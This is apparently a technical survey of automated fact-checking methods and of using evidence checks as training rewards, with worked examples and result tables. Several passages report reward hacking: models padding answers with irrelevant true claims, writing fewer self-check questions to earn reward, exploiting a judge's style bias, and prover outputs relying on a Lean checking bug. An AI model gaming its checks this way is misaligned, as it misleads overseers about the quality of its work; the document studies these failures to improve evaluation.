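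*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of automatic checks on 13 published versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program proved that there was a defect, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. These figures aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and some warnings are harmless. Half of the 398 defects came from one benchmark, ProverBench, and involved axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

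Faulty statements can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Other statements were easier than the problems they were meant to represent. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 was weaker than Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes an agent that spent several turns proving lemmas about 1,152 input vectors before checking the project's files, where 1,152 was the number of coefficients in a polynomial.

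The software around the kernel can also fail. Before Lean version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it and released a stricter checking program.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested whether language models could find bad translations by comparing the original problem with the Lean statement. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. They recommend using models to select statements for review and leaving the final decision to human experts.

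## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Most statements about the world have no test suite and no formal proof, so an automated checker has to compare them with documents. A long response may contain dozens of such statements, some right and some wrong.

### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes this biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, the second in 1921." The usual checker works in five steps:

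1. It splits the text into atomic claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and she won the second in 1921.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, here by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". Researchers call this decontextualization.
3. It retrieves passages for each claim from a fixed store, such as Wikipedia, or from a web search.
4. An LLM judge compares each claim with its passages and labels it supported or not.
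5. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

Curie won her second prize in 1911, so the evidence supports three of the four claims. The biography's factual precision is 3/4, or 75%.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure for biographies, with Wikipedia as the store. People first labelled the claims by hand, at about $4 per biography, and found a factual precision of 42.5% for InstructGPT and 58.3% for ChatGPT, two early OpenAI models. Min and colleagues then automated the labelling. When ChatGPT labelled InstructGPT's claims from memory, the estimated factual precision was 82.1%, far above the 42.5% from human labels. With retrieved passages, the estimate was 47.6%.

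The best automatic version for each model came within two points of the human score. Min and colleagues call this difference an error rate, but it compares averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller judge based on Meta's LLaMA, but its overall estimates were worse for two of the three models tested because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The better average is more useful for ranking models on a leaderboard, but a developer who wants to know which claims are wrong needs the better individual verdicts.

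Factual precision also takes no account of omissions. A biography consisting only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 100%.

### SAFE and VeriScore

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues released in 2024, applied the method to other topics. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague references and drops claims that it considers irrelevant. It also scores responses with F1@K, which penalises short answers. With S supported claims out of T, and K as the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

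precision P = S / T

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 10, the Curie biography has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.3, so its F1@K is 0.43. The one-claim biography has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so its F1@K is 0.18.

SAFE and FActScore both try to check everything in a response. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better", which no search could settle. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. It reads the surrounding sentences while extracting a claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Three people compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

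### Faster and search-driven checkers

Checking every claim separately is slow. For a response of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes about 60 calls to models and the search engine, which take roughly 100 seconds. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) searches once per sentence, then extracts and judges all the claims in a single model call, which makes it 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, but VeriScore also supplied its training labels, so the correlation measures how well it copies VeriScore, including any mistakes.

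*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to control the search itself. The model groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches and reuses the evidence for every claim in the group.

Zheng and colleagues compared these checkers with human labels on a benchmark called FaStFact-Bench. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The last column is a false-positive rate if the property being checked is whether the evidence supports the claim.

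| Checker | Searches per response | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, 8 billion parameters | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | none | 72.2 | 42.1% |

By this comparison, SAFE accepted almost two-thirds of the claims that people had labelled unsupported, and even EAVer accepted more than a third. However, the rows don't cover exactly the same claims, because each checker splits responses into claims in its own way and the comparison scores only claims whose wording resembles one on the human list. FActScore's claims matched that list far less often than EAVer's did.

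The last row shows that a strong model working from memory surprisingly scored higher on macro F1 than all four older checkers that searched. EAVer also relies on memory when its confidence is high. This saves searches, but a "supported" verdict can then mean that the model judged the claim true from memory, without retrieving any evidence.

### Truth, support and the absence of contradiction

Four properties of a claim are easy to confuse. A claim is true if it matches the world. It is supported if the retrieved passages establish it, and uncontradicted if nothing in them conflicts with it. It is faithful to a supplied document, such as an article the model has to summarise, if that document supports it, even if the document is wrong.

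Suppose the evidence store contains one short article, which gives Marie Curie's birthplace and prizes but doesn't mention her sister Bronisława. A checker that passes a claim only if it finds support would reject the true claim that Bronisława was a doctor, while a checker that passes every claim unless it finds a contradiction would accept it.

| Claim | True? | Article | "Support found" | "No contradiction found" |
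|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | yes | Warsaw | pass | pass |
| Curie was born in Paris | no | Warsaw | fail | fail |
| Curie's sister was a doctor | yes | nothing on the sister | fail | pass |
| Curie's sister was a lawyer | no | nothing on the sister | fail | pass |

If the checkers are meant to test for truth, the support checker wrongly rejects the doctor claim about the sister, and the contradiction checker wrongly accepts the lawyer claim. Neither checker can tell the two claims apart, because the store contains no evidence that distinguishes them.

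The choice between these rules affects a large share of claims. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model responses against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. Another 2.2% had both supporting and contradicting results. For the remaining 40%, the results were inconclusive about at least part of the claim. A checker that required support would accept 176 of the claims, while one that rejected only claims with contradicting evidence would accept 304.

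VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" unless the evidence supports it. In this sample, 144 claims would get that label, but the evidence plainly contradicted only nine of them. An "unsupported" label is therefore weak evidence of an error, because it usually means the search didn't settle whether the claim was true.

Faithfulness can conflict with truth. If a supplied article wrongly gives 1868 as Curie's year of birth, a summary that corrects it to 1867 is true but unfaithful to the article. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether a GPT-4o-mini judge could judge faithfulness separately from truth. When articles were altered to support a false claim, the judge scored the true but unfaithful summary above the faithful one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unfaithful summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.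 The judge seems to have drawn partly on its own knowledge, which makes it less reliable for checking faithfulness, though it helps if the goal is truth.

### Evidence that is found but not used

When an evidence check is wrong, the search may have missed the evidence, or the checker may have misused what the search found. Pavlíček and colleagues separated these causes by tracing the evidence from the store to the final verdict. Their 293 claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets built on Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters received up to eight passages per claim and classified the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. AVeriTeC also has a label for conflicting evidence.

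They checked every claim against two kinds of store. The small stores held only evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected. The one for FEVER, for example, held 46 passages for all 100 claims. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

With the small stores, a single search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still gave the wrong verdict on 78 of the 293 claims. In 34 of these errors, it returned "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted", and the judge had the complete evidence in 33 of those 34 cases.

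The judge abstained in 15 of the 33 cases. Some of these abstentions are arguable. For example, one passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction. The annotators concluded that it was not a horror film, but the judge abstained. In the other 18 cases, the judge reached a verdict, but the program replaced it with "not enough information" because it broke a validation rule. These rules are meant to ensure that a passage backs every verdict.

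One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was false, and it marked the passage as refuting the claim, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no supporting passage backed this verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". The rule correctly detected the inconsistency, but it could only abstain. In all five cases of this kind, taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the correct label.

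This contradiction extends beyond one small model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten judges from eight model families, and eight of the ten reached verdicts that conflicted with their own assessments of the passages.

Other rules overturned verdicts that were correct. Of the 24 verdicts the rules changed across all 293 claims, ten went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and nine from one wrong label to another. The most harmful rule was meant for claims about what somebody said. It looked for words such as "announced" and "declared", then checked whether the evidence established who spoke and what they said. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. One of the claims was that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date, which the rule treated as a quotation. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%,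 just below the 66% a program would get by calling every claim refuted.

With the full stores, accuracy fell on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Small stores | Full stores | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | −19.0 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | −17.2 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | −29.0 |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, most of the loss came from the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these right with the small stores but only 14 with the full store. It did about as well as before on claims with a definite answer, so the difficulty of finding evidence among millions of passages explains little of the loss. The small stores contained nothing about the subject of most of the 65 claims, so the judge abstained. The full store contained pages on the subject, and the judge then usually declared the claim supported or refuted.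 Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the new passages justified some of those verdicts.

Retrieval was a larger problem on AVeriTeC. For only six claims did the judge receive a passage from every page the annotators had cited. The evidence also changed from the annotators' short answers to the text of web pages, so the 29-point loss can't be attributed to the size of the store alone. Letting the model plan further searches did not recover the losses, even with around ten model calls per claim.

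### Errors in splitting

The score also depends on how the checker divides the text. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) compared methods on the same set of biographies from 12 language models. The average score was 33.0% when the judge saw each bare claim, 46.0% when the program first added context to the claims, and 61.5% when the judge saw both a claim and the full sentence it came from. The comparison doesn't establish which figure is closest to the truth, but the range is wider than the gap that Min and colleagues measured between InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

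Adding context to a claim can clarify who it is about, but can also turn a true claim into a false one. Suppose a biography of Quentin Tarantino wrongly calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. One of its atomic claims, "He was a director", is true, but the judge may be unable to identify "he". If the program rewrites the claim as "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", the judge will reject it because of the added words.

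Splitting a sentence too finely can hide an error among trivial claims. From one sentence, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If no evidence supports the praise, the sentence still scores half because the first two claims are supported. Some sentences also lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for later ones, where a checker needs to verify the connection between the events.

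An alternative is to judge whole sentences, as *DeepFact* (2026) does when checking long research reports, to avoid errors from splitting. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradicted, the whole sentence gets that label. This is strict, since Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) judges only some sentences whole. Its program maps the links between the people, places and things in a sentence, then judges the sentence whole if the map is simple, or checks the links separately if the map has disconnected parts or long chains.

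### Faulty sources and misleading texts

A checker that requires a source to support each claim will accept the source's mistakes. If the source is out of date, the checker will also reject current facts, as it would with an outdated reference answer. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited a film with "various" awards for its director, although a table on the same page listed only one. A checker using that page would find a passage that matched a response copying the error.

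Of the 30 claims they examined that human annotators had labelled unsupported, this was the only one that involved a mistake in Wikipedia. In seven others, Wikipedia didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if true, such as an actor's part in a film, and the annotators treated the omission as evidence against the claim. That is more reasonable for a leading role in a famous film than for a donation to charity, which was another of the seven. The choice of source also affects scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five methods of training models to be more factual and found that changing the evidence source affected the results more than any of the methods did.

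A text can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a report might state correctly that a hospital adopted a new drug in June and that deaths rose in July. Both claims would pass, but a reader will infer that the drug caused the deaths, and the checker never tests that inference because no sentence states it. Omissions can mislead in a similar way. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. They caution that FActScore may not suit texts that deceive by implication. None of the checkers described here tests for misleading implications or omissions, and there is little evidence on how often they occur.

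### Scores raised by empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested whether adding text with no factual content could raise a summary's faithfulness score. They used six automatic measures: five older or specially trained models and the GPT-4o-mini judge. The added text was either the phrase "the document discusses" or a statement that the summary agreed with the document.

The added words raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average for four of the five models, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one example, chosen because the effect was large, adding the fragment "The document discusses" raised the score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49 on MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking. The phrases scored even higher without a summary. Adding them hardly changed the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores.

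Those measures date from 2024, and a checker that extracts only verifiable claims should discard such phrases before judging any claims. But true, irrelevant statements can still raise factual precision, because every claim counts equally. Adding four supported sentences about Warsaw to the Curie biography would raise its precision from 3/4 to 7/8, even though the date of the second prize would still be wrong. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from long answers by several models, factual precision fell by 4 to 15 points. How a model responds when training rewards such padding is a separate question.

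### Errors in the benchmarks for fact-checkers

The datasets for testing these checkers contain errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document and a label for whether the document supports it. Four language models checked every example, and three LLM judges reviewed the reasoning wherever a model disagreed with the label. People then inspected the 344 cases in which all three judges found the reasoning sound.

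The label was wrong in 117 of these cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly mistaken in only 68. Wrongly labeled and ambiguous examples therefore made up at least 16% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because nobody inspected the examples on which all four models agreed with the label.

Many ambiguous cases depended on what the reader is assumed to know. In one, the document referred to "United" and the statement being checked referred to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A model that knows the nickname will find support in the document that a person who doesn't know it will miss. Other cases involved rounding, such as whether a statement can give 1,000.3 as 1,000.

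Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the checkers. On the original collection, MiniCheck ranked second of nine, with a macro F1 of 73.4 compared with 72.7 for OpenAI's o1. On the cleaned set it ranked fifth, with 81.2 compared with o1's 85.4. MiniCheck had done unusually well on the ambiguous examples, where it scored 30.9 against the original labels and o1 scored 9.4. A developer using the original scores would have picked MiniCheck over o1 partly because it agreed with labels that people could reasonably dispute.

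## Using evidence checks as rewards

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show why an evidence check alone makes a poor reward. A model that responded to every question by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article would score perfectly on factual precision, and a long article would also contain many supported claims, but the model would answer almost none of the questions.

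As the Curie examples showed, leaving claims out or adding irrelevant true ones can raise factual precision without correcting any errors. In an early training run, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore combined precision with two other terms:

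R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μV

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, so the first term is factual precision, with 1 added to T to avoid dividing by zero. The added 1 also penalizes very short answers, since an answer with only one claim gets at most 0.5 on this term. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third rewards relevance and general quality. The original model writes its own answer and compares it with the new one. V is 1 if it picks the new one and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

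Take two answers to the question about Wildes. The direct one has 17 supported claims out of 19, and the judge prefers it to the original model's answer. The other adds ten true claims about immigration law, which makes 27 out of 29, and the judge does not prefer it. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| Terms in the reward | Direct answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.850 | 0.900 |
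| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.979 | 0.933 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 1.239 | 1.233 |

The direct answer scores higher only when the reward includes relevance, and a large weight on detail nearly eliminates its advantage. Relevance adds only 0.1, so it can't offset a large difference in precision. A recited article with 99 supported claims out of 99 would get 0.99 for precision and nothing for relevance, which is still more than the direct answer's 0.95. The formula therefore doesn't prevent the outcome in the thought experiment. It can still work in practice because GRPO compares only responses the model actually produces, and a model that normally answers questions is unlikely to recite an unrelated article.

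Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older Meta model, with each version of the reward. The results below are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
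| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims rather than shortening the answers to a few safe ones, but more of the supported claims were irrelevant. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims but made the answers worse. A developer who looked only at precision would have picked the model with the lowest win rate. The relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

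Earlier work, such as a 2023 method by Tian and colleagues, used evidence checks to choose preference pairs for DPO. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried this, DPO nearly matched their main model's precision (67.8% against 68.1%), but its win rate was only 37.8%, about 17 points lower. They had chosen the pairs by precision, without a relevance verdict, so it is fairer to compare DPO with GRPO trained on precision alone, where the gap in win rate is about 6 points.

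### Rewarding the absence of contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward. A response gets 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Padding can't raise the reward, because 1 is the maximum and a response with an existing contradiction still gets 0. If the evidence contradicts either of the direct answer's two unsupported claims about Wildes, both the direct answer and the padded one get 0.

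This reward removes the benefit of padding but doesn't favour relevant answers, so an accurate recital of irrelevant facts would still get 1. The method therefore depends on the KL penalty to keep answers useful. In one experiment with a weak penalty (coefficient 0.001), the model learned to write short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

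To avoid searching the web during training, the developers collected the evidence beforehand. They took prompts from a dataset of real conversations with OpenAI models. For each prompt, they searched Google using the answer in the dataset, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages closest to the new response, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole response in one call.

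The saved pages mostly cover what the stored answer discussed, so a false claim about something else may pass, as the one about Curie's sister did in the earlier example.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The second row is for a reward based on VeriScore. The last column covers ten general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General average |
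|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Although the average stayed steady, some individual scores changed. With the binary reward, the IFEval score fell from 87.2 to 85.2, while the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 62.4 to 66.4. The developers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which helped limit how far these scores could fall.

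The VeriScore reward in this comparison was only the share of supported claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no term for detail or relevance, so the reward resembles the precision-only reward in the other paper, which also made answers worse. Their experiment shows that the binary reward beats precision alone, but doesn't test it against precision combined with a relevance verdict. We can't use the two papers' quality scores to make that comparison, because AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed set of answers, while the other paper's win rate compares a model with its own earlier version.

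Only the reward that judged the whole response and gave no partial credit preserved answer quality. Quality still dropped when the developers made VeriScore binary, with a pass at 50% supported claims. It also dropped when they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, because the model added true but less relevant statements. When the checker rated the whole response from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles.

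### Learning to say "I don't know"

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so the binary reward gives it 1. Suppose that, of a model's eight answers to a question, two are correct, one is "I don't know" and five are wrong. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +1.29 each and the wrong answers −0.77 each. If the model had been wrong seven times and abstained once, the abstention would get +2.65. If all eight answers were correct, the rewards would be equal and training would not push the model to abstain. Training therefore increases abstention mainly on questions the model tends to get wrong.

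After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's short factual questions when its instructions allowed it to. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of the total, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the model abstained 27.5% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets, so training hadn't made it less able to answer.

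The model gives fewer correct answers because an abstention receives the same reward as a correct answer. Once the model starts abstaining on a question it could sometimes answer, the reward does not encourage it to try answering again.

In long answers, the model left out individual claims instead of refusing to answer. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This is a large improvement for readers, though 45.8% of the claims in the shorter biographies were still wrong.

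The benefit looks smaller on F1@K, a measure that counts omissions. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained several models with both kinds of reward. The table gives the models' average F1@K scores over five benchmarks.

| Model | No further training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
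| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards produced scores within a point of each other on every model, and neither clearly helped the two smaller Qwen models. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse whole questions when unsure produced a far worse score of 30.2.

The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses evidence checks to prepare fine-tuning examples. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, a program labels the step reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. The model then learns to produce both the labels and the cautious answer. This method did best on all four models, but GPT-5 helped write the examples, and VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores.

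### Checking answers against supplied documents

Doctors and lawyers often need an answer that follows from a particular set of documents. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer questions from the US bar exam. A response can earn 1 point for valid formatting, 1 for correctness and 2 for grounding, which measures whether the evidence supports the response's reasoning.

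The grounding score comes from an entailment model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. The model compares the reasoning with each section of the record separately, and each section's score is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. The program keeps the score furthest from zero and rescales it to between 0 and 1. Scoring the sections separately prevents the rest of a long record from obscuring the relevant passage, but a strong match in one section can hide a contradiction in another. If one section scores 0.9 and another −0.8, the reward depends only on the 0.9.

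For Llama-3.2-3B, the F1 score of its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share that were wrong and contradicted by the record fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. The gain in accuracy came from the reference diagnoses, since rewards for correctness and format alone produced an F1 score of 57.5. Adding the grounding reward lowered the F1 score to 54.5 but raised the average grounding score from 0.564 to 0.770.

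On the bar exam, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that had good support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. The model's accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error for a test of 173 questions.

A checker that reads the response may be swayed by it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, avoid this by hiding the response from the checker. One model takes three roles in turn:

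1. It answers a question from supplied documents.
2. It turns each important number in the answer into a question. If the answer dates Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1921, it might ask in which year she won that prize.
3. It answers these new questions from the documents, without seeing the original answer. If the documents say 1911, the two numbers don't match.

The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 otherwise. The method could in principle check any claim, but this version checks only numbers, so a wrong name would pass.

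Training still improved general faithfulness to documents. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on two faithfulness benchmarks, RAGTruth and FaithBench, rose from 55.2% to 75.2%. On a third, FACTS Grounding, another version of the trained model scored 85.2%, up from 57.1%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the developers picked the saved version with the best average on the evaluation benchmarks.

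The all-or-nothing reward also did better than one proportional to the share of wrong numbers, averaging 61.3 across seven tests compared with 55.5. Most of that advantage came from questions that require combining several documents. On FACTS Grounding, the two rewards scored almost the same, at 76.6 and 77.0.

As training continued, the model wrote fewer questions about its answers. Every question is another chance to fail, so asking fewer makes the reward easier to earn even if the answer is no more accurate. Telling the model to write at least three questions greatly slowed the decline.

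### Doing the retrieval before training

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves all the retrieval to a preparation stage. The original model answers each training question eight times, and a program extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The important supported claims become a checklist for that question. A second model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

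During reinforcement learning, the reward has separate terms for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and the average estimated truth of all the claims, plus smaller terms for format, length and general quality. The table shows how the balance between these terms affected Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall are for LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, and the win rate is for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers.

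| Factual part of the reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5% | 66.1% | not applicable |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Estimated truth only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Half checklist, half estimated truth | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding only estimated truth produced the cautious, incomplete answers that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had feared. The combined reward avoided this. Its 94.6% win rate is less impressive than it looks because the opponent was a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, and the checklist alone won just as often, with slightly lower precision.

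The checklist contains only facts that the original model could already state, so the method teaches a model to use its existing knowledge rather than teaching it new facts. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also reinforce the original model's mistakes, although checking the claims against Wikipedia reduces that risk.

### The cost of a verdict

The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled about 16,000 responses in their main training run, and checking them one after another would take 22 days. By running the model calls and searches in parallel, they cut the time to under five seconds per response, or less than a day for the whole run. The faster checker needed 32 Nvidia H100 chips, as many as the training itself.

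The binary reward needs no claim extraction and no live search. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that it processes two to four times as many responses as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

Moving retrieval out of training saves more time. In a test on 50 responses with parallel processing, the checklist and truth estimates took 2.0 seconds per response, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. They needed no searches, while FActScore made about 52 per response and VeriScore about 33. The preparation took 20 hours, but faster checking would make up that time after roughly 8,400 responses, and developers can reuse the results in later runs.

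### Similar checkers in training and evaluation

If a similar checker supplies both the rewards and the final scores, a model can appear more factual simply because it has learned what that checker accepts. VeriScore accepted about half of the unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, so a model trained and scored with it could do well while still making many unsupported claims.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reply that they used different models for training and final evaluation. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims in training, while the original VeriScore program, with its own fine-tuned models, produced the final scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the relevance verdicts in training, but GPT-4o judged the final comparisons. Using different models guards against the quirks of any one model, but it does less about faults in the shared design, which still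 splits a response into claims, searches Google and ignores misleading omissions. The researchers acknowledge that the trained model may have adapted to the kinds of responses VeriScore scores highly.

Tamo and colleagues rescored their models with a different entailment model. The share of correct, well-supported diagnoses still rose for all five models, by 1 to 16 points, but the gains were smaller than with the entailment model used in training. They suggest this is because the second entailment model was weaker on medical text. Some of the difference could also come from responses that suited the first one in particular.

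A training judge's scores can rise much more than a stronger evaluator's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a training judge's scores with those of a reference panel on medical and science questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger training judge reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

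The best evidence that evidence rewards improve accuracy comes from tests that don't use an evidence check. PopQA and GPQA have reference answers, and the binary reward greatly reduced wrong answers on both. Long answers have no such reference, so the most direct test would be to have people check a sample. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not do this because of the cost, which they put at $4 per response, based on Min and colleagues' figure. At that price, checking 200 answers each from the original and trained models would cost $1,600.

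## Checker errors the model cannot exploit

Suppose a checker rejects one in five correct responses at random. The model can't learn to avoid or provoke these errors. Correct responses still get a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so training can still work, but with a weaker signal.

### Random errors and Youden's J

A checker's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Let f be the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. The checker then accepts any wrong response with probability f and any correct one with probability 1 − n, regardless of the prompt, wording or format. If one of those features makes an error more likely, the error is systematic.

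If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a correct response earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns f. The gap between them is Youden's J:

J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, a correct response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts everything or tosses a coin, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

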